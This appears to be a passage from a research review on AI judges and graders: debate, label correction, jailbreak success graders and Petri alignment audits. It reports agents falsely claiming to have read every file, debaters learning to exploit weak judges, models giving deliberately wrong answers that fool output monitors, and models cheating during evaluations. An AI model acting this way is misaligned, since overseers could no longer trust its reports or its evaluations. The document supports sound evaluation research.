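3. Otherwise Claude Opus 4.8 received the agent's final reply and report, along with a list of the files it had and hadn't opened. It didn't get the transcript. It decided whether the agent had claimed a complete review, admitted the gap or left it unmentioned.

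Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those runs they claimed to have read everything, in 27.5% they didn't mention the gap, and in 19.6% they admitted it. Smyth and colleagues combine the first two groups into a "misleading" rate of 80.4%. The 52.8% is firmer evidence of misleading reports, because an agent can have good reasons to search files instead of opening each one, and it is less clear how much detail about that it owes the reader.

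In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proof files and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In another, GPT-5.6-sol also reported reading all 240, and it had opened every one. A judge that saw only the two reports would have little basis for telling which was true, but a list of the files each agent opened shows the difference. Counting opened files is still a lenient measure, because GPT-5.6-sol's run counted as complete even though it had seen only 57% of the lines.

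Smyth and colleagues had the judge grade each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed on 91.1% of the runs, which shows that the judge is consistent. The evidence for the reading record is stronger, because it predicted which defects agents would report. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when every line needed to identify it had appeared in their tool results, but only 1.8% of the time when some of those lines hadn't. Agents that falsely claimed completeness missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file.

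### Where planted and natural faults agree

Showing a judge the agent's steps doesn't guarantee that it will check the agent's closing claims against them. Mohammadi planted invented promises, and a judge with the full record passed most of them. Advani looked at agents' own failures, and judges with the tool results could barely separate false successes from real ones. The causes may differ, since Mohammadi's planted promises accompanied work that was otherwise correct.

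They agree less on how much seeing the steps helps. Mohammadi also had the 14-billion-parameter model run the support desk itself for 60 episodes. A rule checker found faults in 13, and in every one the agent had stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty episodes and 18 of the 47 that passed the checker. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the faulty episodes and 4 of the others. Their balanced accuracies were about 0.73 and 0.69, so the large advantage of seeing the steps had disappeared.

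Thirteen faults are too few for a firm conclusion, and the checker can't detect needless look-ups or invented promises. But the planted early stops were clearly easier for the step-checking judge, which caught 44 of 50 in the same round of tests. Those runs ended with a message that the agent was still looking into the matter. In the seven natural cases the judge missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded as if the problem was resolved.

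Bodhwani and colleagues found a similar difference. They made agents worse on purpose, mainly by limiting their output length or number of steps, then tested a free check of whether each conversation had run to completion. On these agents, the check had a rank correlation of 0.87 with true success, compared with 0.80 for a language-model judge. When agents failed without such limits, 96.5% of the failed conversations ended normally, and the check's correlation dropped to 0.51.

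## Judges weaker than the models they grade

A weaker judge is worse at the task than the model it grades. It can get the verdict wrong even with all the evidence, so its problem differs from a blind judge's. Researchers who study how to supervise powerful AI systems have often simulated weak judges by hiding evidence from them, which makes the two problems easy to confuse.

Lack of ability alone can make a judge's scores misleading. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that a judge can rank models better than itself in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge grades models on 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing their answers with its own, 80 of which are right. Every model below gets those 80 questions right, plus some of the 20 that the judge got wrong.

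| Model | Correct answers | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 90 |
| Q | 95 | 85 |
| A perfect model | 100 | 80 |

A model loses a point each time it avoids one of the judge's mistakes. The proof assumes that the models get right everything the judge gets right, which is only roughly true of real models. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B graded ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which it scored 79% itself. Its ranking was far from the correct order, though not fully reversed.

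### Hiding a story from the judge

In 2018 Irving and others proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one when the opponent is looking for its flaws. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for a single answer and the judge questions it. The consultant typically has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

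To test debate, researchers needed judges who knew less than the debaters. They got them by hiding a text:

1. The researchers take a long story, a question about it and two possible answers, one of them right.
2. The debaters or the consultant read the story and argue for the answers they were assigned. They can quote the story, and a program confirms that each quotation really appears in it.
3. The judge reads the question, the two answers and the arguments, but never the story, and chooses an answer.

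The judge also answers with no help, and sometimes with the full story. With no help, it should score about 50% if the question reveals nothing about the answer.

In the first experiments, debates between humans with only one or two turns each didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. Debate worked better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which also used human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that judges made many of their mistakes in those consultancies because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debate didn't help when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

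In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got debate to work with stronger models as debaters. With no help, model judges were right 48% of the time and human judges 60%. After reading debates, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%.

These gains are large, but the judges' main handicap was that they hadn't read the story, and a confirmed quotation gives them some of the missing evidence. Debate also gives each side a reason to quote passages that its opponent would rather leave out, while a consultant can omit them.

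### When nothing is hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, pointed out that hiding a text is an artificial way to make a judge weak, because future systems will probably surpass people in reasoning and knowledge as well as in what they have read. They therefore ran nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three, the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, difficult science questions and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges ranged from the much smaller Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

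Debate beat consultancy on every task. On tasks with a text hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge working alone, but did worse than the same judge reading the full text. On tasks without a hidden text, debate had little or no advantage over the judge working alone, even when the judge was moderately weaker than the debaters.

The results differ because a debate can't add missing evidence when the judge already has the whole of a maths problem. The judge also does better alone when nothing is hidden, which leaves less room to improve. A debate can still help by pointing to a step the judge can check. But if the judge can't follow the step, it has to choose between two arguments it doesn't understand, and it may pick the more persuasive one.

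Debate's win over consultancy is not very impressive, because a consultant who is wrong half the time is a poor source of help. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also tested versions in which the model chose its own side. In consultancy, the judge was convinced equally often whether the consultant had chosen the right or the wrong answer, so training a model on such verdicts could reinforce its existing mistakes. In debate, the judge was much better at rejecting a wrong choice, though a bit worse at accepting a right one.

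Kenton and colleagues studied models that had not been trained to debate, and suspected that their judges, tuned mostly to answer questions directly, were unused to judging arguments. Later experiments trained models to debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Wells and others in which training against a weaker judge raised accuracy in mathematics but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge. In another, also led by Kenton, debate training led to less reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) than a standard method based on AI feedback.

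A weaker judge is more reliable if it can check small facts instead of weighing whole arguments. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who wants to know whether a conference schedule has any conflicts. If the schedule has to meet 50 requirements and breaks one, checking one requirement at random has a 2% chance of finding the problem, however persuasive the model that wrote the schedule. More checks raise that chance, but they also give a tired organiser more opportunities to make a mistake and reject a schedule that is fine, so the number of checks has to balance the two risks. The method makes up for limited ability only because the organiser has access to fixed records of speakers and rooms.

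### Debates judged by people and by models

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues used ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and hid no text from the judges. The researchers wrote ten pairs of true and false statements about each topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, taking three turns each of at most 100 words. Judges chose a statement and gave their confidence, read the debate, and then chose again. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. The five human experiments had 507 participants in total.

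| Human judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, with weighted voting among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages match 38 correct answers from 92 people before debate and 53 after, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The difference between 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy could also be due to chance with groups of about this size. Carro and colleagues say the benefit carries over to related subtopics, but the p-value for that result is 1.0, so it is not evidence for their claim. The result for weighted voting is stronger, with an improvement of nearly 20 points to a level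 that is hard to attribute to guessing.

Results for model judges were mixed. When the researchers didn't give the models a prior belief to adopt, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. Across more than 40 experiments with models, debate produced no comparable gain in most settings, and adding more model judges didn't help significantly either.

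The people and models in the study differed in how much they already knew, which complicates the contrast its title suggests. Many of the people didn't know the facts, so the debaters could tell them something new. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 already chose the right statement about 85% of the time, so their accuracy had much less room to rise and more room to fall. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these two models also weren't far behind the debaters in ability. The small open models among the judges, such as Llama 3.1 8B, were much further behind.

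The study gives a reason to be careful with panels of similar judges. When copies of one model discussed a debate and disagreed, a correct minority gave up its answer more often than an incorrect minority corrected itself. This happened even when the correct minority had reported more confidence. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

### Choosing between research proposals

Some tasks have no known answer yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which matters if AI systems are to take over some of that work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

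The test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who reported strong confidence had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and a model has to pick the one the researcher preferred. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, picked correctly 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would pick correctly 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

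Even the 60% may be partly luck. On 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, and if 19 models guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60%. There is some evidence that Fable 5 did more than guess, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and by the same amount when it scored proposals one at a time. But general ability doesn't guarantee a good score on this test, since Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents.

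Some of the models' errors came from focusing on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Models often did this even though they, like the researchers, had instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs. Reversing the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

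The human figure of 77% applies to cases that somebody found clear after talking them over. Researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, which is about chance, before discussion and without any selection for confidence. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the models had no chance to confer. Another estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that the models couldn't search the web. One of the benchmark's makers replied that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion.

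None of the judges, human or model, could see the evidence that would settle whether the proposed research was worth doing, such as whether the method worked, whether the finding held for other models, and whether anyone could use it. The researchers had to guess, and in transcripts of their discussions, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about matters like how well a technique would generalise. Another 17% came from somebody misreading a proposal. A high score on this test would show that a model shares experienced researchers' preferences, which would help predict their feedback, but it wouldn't show that the research they prefer succeeds.

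Another benchmark, *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), does let models see results. It gives a model a fixed research problem and has it design a series of experiments. A separate coding agent runs each experiment and reports the outcome before the model plans the next one. Across eight tasks, the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much experimental computation as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two benchmarks test different skills, so we can't attribute the contrast to the visible results alone. But *TasteVal* measures research judgment by what the experiments achieve, so it doesn't need a panel's opinion.

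### Adding a few human labels

If a judge is unreliable, one option is to pay people to label a small sample and use it to correct the judge's verdicts on everything else. Prediction-powered inference does this in three steps:

1. The judge grades a large number of answers, N.
2. People who can see the evidence label a smaller random sample of n answers, and the judge grades those as well.
3. The average gap between the people's labels and the judge's verdicts on the sample becomes a correction to the judge's average on the rest.

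This is the PPI++ estimate given earlier with its weight, λ, set to 1.

Suppose people label 200 answers and pass 74% of them, while the judge passes 82% of the same answers. The judge's pass rate is 8 points too high, so if it passes 80% of another 10,000 answers, the corrected estimate is 72%. Unlike the earlier correction for error rates, this method needs new labels for every model, so it avoids the error of applying one model's rates to another.

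The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, but it can still be imprecise. Its variance is

variance of the judge's verdicts / N + variance of (judge's verdict − human label) / n

Grading more answers with the judge shrinks the first term at little cost, but shrinking the second requires more human labels. If the judge's errors are erratic, the second term can be so large that simply averaging the human labels would give a better estimate. PPI++ therefore lowers λ when the judge's verdicts are uninformative.

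With the best weight and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the human labels count as if there were more of them, by a factor of

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better with the same information when labels and verdicts are both yes or no.

This formula shows how much a judge gains from seeing the evidence. With the error rates given earlier for Kumar and colleagues' judge of news summaries, and 30% of the sentences faulty, ρ² is about 0.03 for the blind judge and 0.24 for the informed one. Even if the blind judge grades a million sentences, it makes 100 human labels only as informative as about 103. With the informed judge, they are as informative as about 131.

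The method can't fix errors in the human labels. If the labelers also lack the evidence, it will correct the judge towards their opinion and leave any error they share. For research proposals like those in TASTE, it would give a better estimate of what researchers prefer.

### A limit on the labels saved

Dorner and colleagues' main result is that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the factor can't exceed 2. The judge can save at most half of the human labels, however many answers it grades.

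If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, a judge that is right at most 90% of the time makes at least 100 wrong verdicts, as many as the model's wrong answers. The most useful judge within this bound catches all 100 wrong answers but also flags 100 right ones, so half of its flags are false. For this judge, ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8. As wrong answers become rarer, the best possible factor approaches 2.

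A judge that passes every answer is useless, but it can have the same 90% agreement. Agreement is also a poor guide to whether a judge's raw scores will rank models correctly. At an agreement rate of r, the judge's average can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction, so two models could differ by up to 2(1 − r) and still be ranked in the wrong order. At 85% agreement, about the rate GPT-4 reached with experts on MT-Bench, that difference can be as large as 30 percentage points.

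The bound rests on several assumptions:

- The people label a random sample of the answers.
- Each answer is simply right or wrong.
- The estimate has to be unbiased, and the method knows nothing about the judge beyond its verdicts.
- The judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model is right.

The last assumption is reasonable when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one, but it fails when judging is much easier. Access to evidence can make judging easier. For example, a judge that can read the payment record may be right about refunds far more often than the agent that issued them. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge making half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of labels needed by up to three quarters.

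In the paper's tests, the saving was usually smaller than the bound allows. With strong judges on MMLU, the factor stayed below 2 except when they graded Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving. Llama 3.1 405B then slightly exceeded a factor of 2 when grading a model that was 5% less accurate, but not when grading Claude 3.5, which was more accurate than the judge. These models are from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

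More careful sampling, such as labeling separate random samples of easy and hard questions, might save a little more. But when Dorner and colleagues compared such sampling with and without a judge, the judge still rarely saved more than half of the labels for the strongest models. Later work has mostly added assumptions or changed the problem. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and lets them vary between different kinds of output. The bound assumes that nobody has reliable prior limits on those rates. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) studies how to find the best few items from pairwise comparisons. There, correcting a cheap judge cost less than using a frontier model for most purposes. But the frontier model found all of the best items, so it was still worth paying for when missing one mattered.

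## Grading harmful answers without checking that they work

Developers test a model's resistance to misuse by sending it requests it should refuse, often reworded to get past its safety training (known as jailbreaks). A judge reads each answer, and the attack success rate is the share of requests that got an answer the judge considered harmful. The judge normally has no evidence on whether the instructions in an answer would work, and often the only sure way to find out would be to follow them.

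### Three meanings of success

An attack success rate can measure how often a model doesn't refuse, how often its answers look harmful, or how often its answers would help someone do harm.

| Model | What it does | Did not refuse | Looks harmful | Would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | Refuses 90, answers 10 correctly | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| L | Refuses 40, gives 60 plausible but wrong answers | 60% | 60% | 0% |
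| M | Refuses 20, gives 80 rambling answers | 80% | 0% | 0% |

K refuses most often, so a test that only counts refusals ranks it safest, even though K is the only one of the three that gave anybody useful help.

Early studies mostly counted refusals, treating an answer as a success if it didn't begin with a stock refusal phrase, as Mu (2026) recounts in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. Others reused moderation filters, which check for harmful language. Such filters can miss a harmful answer written in a neutral tone and flag an offensive answer that is useless.

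Most newer graders are language models given instructions, and they differ in what they count as success. JailbreakRadar can accept an answer that only expresses willingness to help, provided it is relevant and does more than repeat the prompt. JailMeter extracts the relevant parts of an answer and checks whether they are complete enough. An "attack success rate" may therefore measure quite different things in two papers that use these graders.

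### Empty successes

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that many published jailbreak successes were useless to an attacker. One jailbreak had a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4, but when they ran it, the answers were generally vacuous or incoherent.

Their own grader, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the answer is a refusal, and how specific and how convincing it is on scales from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, it computes

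score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with the lowest rating on both scales.

Five people rated 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Searching for refusal phrases gave scores that were 0.48 higher than the human ratings on average. Scores from OpenAI's moderation filter were 0.16 lower on average, and were off by 0.76 on answers that people considered at least partly harmful. StrongREJECT's average bias was 0.01. Searching for refusal phrases also ranked the jailbreaks in the wrong order, with a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

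Souly and colleagues explain the empty answers by distinguishing a model's willingness to help from its ability to help. They tested the jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which answers anything, so that only its ability could change. The jailbreaks that best stopped other models from refusing tended to make this model's answers worse. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's scores on ordinary exam questions.

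The choice of grader still decides which jailbreak looks strongest. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight of them on three models with 50 requests each. One grader looked for refusal phrases, one was a classifier trained on human preferences, and one was a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. These are the results for three of the jailbreaks:

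| Jailbreak | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| B | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| C | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Jailbreak A ranked first under phrase matching and last under StrongREJECT's instructions. When the researchers read 50 answers that one model gave under jailbreak A, 31 only restated the request, so phrase matching was clearly wrong about A. Which grader is right about C is harder to determine, because nobody labelled the individual answers. Every grader ranked the three models in the same order when scores were averaged over the eight jailbreaks.

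Many tests also collect several answers to each request and count the request as a success if any of them passes, so a grader's mistakes add up. Nguyen and colleagues give the chance of at least one success in K independent attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the chance of success on each attempt. The same formula works for false alarms. If a grader wrongly passes 1% of harmless answers, there is a 60% chance that it will pass at least one of 90 harmless answers to the same request.

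### Answers that are wrong on purpose

StrongREJECT is good at catching vague or incoherent answers, but an answer can be specific, convincing and wrong. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) found that some leading models deliberately respond to harmful requests with text that sounds harmful but is subtly incorrect or otherwise harmless in practice, even when they have other options. This tendency varied unpredictably within model families, and the researchers found no apparent cause. More capable models were better at writing such answers.

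These answers fooled every monitor in the study that reads only a model's output. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, detected the dishonesty reliably. But outside testers often don't have access to those activations.

In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) used answers from this research to compare graders. In the original experiment, models were given a multiple-choice question in which one option was a strategically dishonest response. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues took 154 answers, each to a different request, from models that had chosen this option. They graded the answers with five existing methods and their own, SEAV, with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge model for all six.

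| Grader | Answers counted as successes |
|---|---|
| Plain judge | 57.8% |
| Plain judge with web search | 57.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 95.5% |
| JADES, which scores the answer on a list of sub-questions | 79.2% |
| JADES with fact-checking | 81.8% |
| SEAV | 42.2% |

Web search lowered the plain judge's count by only one answer, from 89 to 88, even though whether a procedure works is a general fact that a judge can often look up. The instructions may explain this, because they cover whether an answer contains enabling details but not whether those details are correct. Mohammadi's support-desk judge likewise missed most needless look-ups until its instructions included checking the steps.

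SEAV scores whether someone could successfully follow the procedure in an answer. It first splits the answer into steps, searches for evidence on each, and works out which steps have to come before others. This takes about eight model calls and costs roughly 20 cents per answer.

StrongREJECT probably did worst because it rewards practical detail, which most of these answers have. When another model checked for this detail, 85.7% of the dishonest answers had enough, compared with 44.6% of a set of ordinary answers to jailbreaks. The cut-off was also low. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues counted any score above 0.25 as a success, so an answer rated 2 for one quality and 3 for the other would pass with 0.375. Nguyen and colleagues required more than 0.5.

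Nobody checked the 154 answers one by one, which is the main weakness of the comparison. A model that tries to write a wrong answer may get it right by accident, or spoil only a detail that hardly matters. Some of the answers that SEAV counted could therefore be real successes, so 42.2% isn't strictly a false-positive rate. A grader could score 0% by rejecting everything, but SEAV isn't doing that, since it agreed with human labels on 91.6% of 262 ordinary answers. However, when GLM-5 replaced Gemini as its judge model, the share of dishonest answers it counted fell to 18.2%. That change is bigger than the 15 points separating SEAV from the best existing grader, so it's hard to accept the paper's claim that SEAV's results are stable across judge models.

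StrongREJECT agreed with people on 92.0% of the same 262 ordinary answers. Mu also found that StrongREJECT agreed with human labels on 89.5% and 93.0% of the answers in two labelled sets, and JADES on 92.3% and 95.2%. Both graders therefore do well on the kind of answer researchers usually validate them on, but badly on answers a model has written to deceive.

In another test, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues rearranged the steps of 137 how-to procedures so that they would no longer work. Of the procedures each judge had first counted as successes, StrongREJECT changed its verdict on 1.5% and SEAV on 61.0%. Web search evidently made some difference to the plain judge, which changed 81.7% of its verdicts with search and 71.9% without it. When the new order was still valid, the plain judge with search was a little less stable than SEAV, changing 13.3% of its verdicts against 9.6%. But it had counted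 only 60 of the original procedures as successes, while SEAV had counted 136, so its percentages and SEAV's describe different sets of procedures.

### Scoring old successes again

Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues also applied SEAV to multi-step answers that four public datasets had labelled as successful jailbreaks. It rejected 15 of 68 in one (22.1%), 17 of 49 in another (34.7%), 26 of 51 in a third (51.0%) and none of the 77 in the last.

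These disagreements are not proven errors. In the dataset where SEAV rejected half the answers, three human annotators had unanimously labelled every one of them a success. Either the annotators often passed procedures that wouldn't work, or SEAV rejected some that would, and the study doesn't show which. Human reviewers checked parts of SEAV and approved its final score in 62 of 63 cases, but they compared each score with the evidence SEAV had gathered and didn't audit the web checks that produced that evidence.

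### Graders outside familiar conditions

Graders can also fail at the easier task of telling whether a model complied at all. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines four safety graders of a type that usually agrees well with people in validation studies. Jailbreak tests differ from those studies because the answers may be oddly worded, come from an unfamiliar model or concern a subtle kind of harm. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open-weight models and collected 6,642 human labels. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders' average accuracy was between 50% and 60%, a little above chance. Moving the cut-off wouldn't have helped much, since AUROC for one grader and one model ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack method.

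These results are for hard cases, because people labelled only the answers that a version of StrongREJECT had flagged. Nearly all the others were obvious refusals, and labelling them would have used up the budget. The four graders would look considerably better on all the answers in a normal test.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the flagged answers were harmful. It reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers, but gives the percentages as 78% and 22%, the reverse of what the counts imply. The counts fit the paper's remark that higher ratings were rarer. If the counts are right, people judged that 78% of the answers StrongREJECT flagged were harmless, a much worse result than Mu's.

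Even the human raters assessed compliance rather than whether an answer would help. Their instructions allowed them to label an answer harmful even if its content was wrong, so a strategically dishonest answer would count as a success for the attacker.

To correct for false alarms, the researchers multiplied each reported success rate by the grader's precision, the share of its flags that people confirmed. On the smallest model, the attack method with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected one. This method generates a very large number of answers and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful, so it gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. The correction leaves out the harmful answers that a grader misses, though. For single answers, the full relation is

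true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

and recall is unknown because nobody labelled the answers that the first grader had cleared. The corrected rates may be too low.

The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. It also offers a smaller benchmark of the 41 requests that the graders graded most accurately, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. The smaller benchmark gives more trustworthy scores, but it leaves out the requests whose answers are hardest to grade, which may include some of the subtler harms.

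### Harmful answers that graders miss

Most of these errors make models look more dangerous than they are. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) reports large errors in the other direction. Eight graders sorted the same 900 answers from each of two models into four classes: refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The table shows five of the graders.

| Grader | Qwen 2.5 7B complied | Gemma 3 12B complied | Qwen did not refuse | Gemma did not refuse |
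|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 38.4% | 20.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 52.4% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% | 52.0% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 32.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% | 61.2% | 34.3% |

Llama 3.1 8B classified none of Gemma's 900 answers as compliant, while Claude Opus 5 classified 179 as compliant. A developer who used only Llama as a grader might have concluded that Gemma was safe. The usual check of agreement with a reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash in this study, wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the two graders agreed on 78.0% of the answers. Gemini classified 71.6% of the answers as refusals, so a grader that labeled every answer a refusal would have agreed with it almost as often.

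The small graders mostly classified compliant answers as evasion. Bin Safi thinks they judged answers by their presentation instead of their content, since the rubric describes evasion partly by presentation. The problem appeared in general-purpose models of 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to reply with a single word. It may not affect small models trained specifically for grading, which Bin Safi didn't test.

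Comparing rates from different graders can also reverse the order of two models. All eight graders found more compliance in Qwen than in Gemma. But if one paper graded Qwen with Llama 3.1 8B and another graded Gemma with Claude Opus 5, the published rates would be 1.0% and 19.9%, and Qwen would look far safer. (Human annotators put the two models about level, at 27.1% and 28.2%, but from samples too small to rank them.)

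### When refusal is the right measure

A test that counts refusals exaggerates how much help an attacker would get, but a developer may instead want to know how often its model breaks a policy of never engaging with a certain kind of request. A wrong answer breaks that policy just as a correct one does. Correctness also hardly matters for some requests, such as one for a threatening message to a named person, because the message itself is harmful. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues accept that SEAV could understate the risk in such cases, and suggest treating any answer other than a refusal as a failure.

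Refusal rates can also give an earlier warning. A model that complies with a harmful request but gets the procedure wrong is harmless only as long as it lacks the skill, and its successor may comply just as often and get the procedure right. A test of whether answers work would detect the problem only in the successor.

Refusal isn't a perfectly clear category either. A model asked how to steal card data may instead explain how to protect it. When Bin Safi classed such replies as evasion instead of refusal, Qwen's non-refusal rate, as judged by Claude Opus 5, rose by 8.9 points even though no answer had changed, while its compliance rate barely changed.

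Bin Safi recommends publishing the compliance and non-refusal rates side by side, along with the rubric and the number of answers in each class. Readers could then easily spot a grader that never reports compliance. They still couldn't tell whether the compliant answers work, which Bin Safi didn't check, so a claim about how much an attacker would gain needs separate evidence that the answers are correct.

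## Grading alignment from transcripts

Misuse tests measure what a model does when someone asks it for harmful help. Alignment audits also look for bad conduct that nobody requested, such as lying to a user or working around a restriction. A model is aligned if it reliably acts as intended and stays within the limits it is given. Waiting for violations to appear in ordinary use would be slow and risky, so developers have one model stage situations that might provoke them and another grade what happens.

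### How an automated audit works

In October 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released a free auditing tool called Petri. An audit has four steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test. One built-in seed concerns flattery of a user who is having a manic episode.
2. An auditor model turns the seed into a conversation. It invents the user, writes the system prompt and makes up the results of any tools. If the model under test pushes back, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else.
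3. The model under test, called the target, replies and uses the simulated tools.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on a list of dimensions, such as deceiving the user, cooperating with misuse, or taking drastic action on its own initiative. People then review the most concerning transcripts.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, is a joint project with UK AISI's Red Team.

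For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 seeds against every target, which produced 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 then scored every transcript from 0 to 1 on each dimension. Anthropic advises readers to compare models' scores rather than interpret them on their own, because a score depends on how many seeds give the target a chance to misbehave. If more seeds let the target deceive the user, every model's deception score would probably rise.

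*Petri 2.0* reports no measure of agreement between the judges and human labels. The researchers read transcripts to explain some of the scores, but that doesn't give the judges' recall or false-positive rate. Using judges from three companies limits the influence of any one judge's quirks, which matters because Claude Opus 4.5 was both a judge and one of the two best-scoring targets, the other being GPT-5.2. But all three judges read the same transcripts, so none of them can see evidence the transcripts leave out.

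Petri's transcripts have fewer gaps than most records of agents at work. The auditor makes up the tool results, so everything that happens in the simulated world appears in the transcript. A judge can therefore compare what the target did with what it told the user.

### What a transcript can leave out

| Missing from the transcript | Claim that this weakens |
|---|---|
| Reasoning that the model never wrote or its developer withheld | The model didn't know it was breaking a rule, or had no plan to |
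| Effects outside the record | The model's actions did no real harm |
| Whether the model suspected a test | The model would behave the same way in ordinary use |

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a judge that can read it may learn why a model did something. But in *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic ran its own and OpenAI's models with this reasoning off by default, to get more varied behaviour. Outside testers may also lack access to the reasoning, which is why UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* excludes GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from its analysis of reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much reasoning it writes for each action, rarely wrote any for the actions that counted as cheating. A judge can't infer from the missing reasoning that the model thought its actions were allowed.

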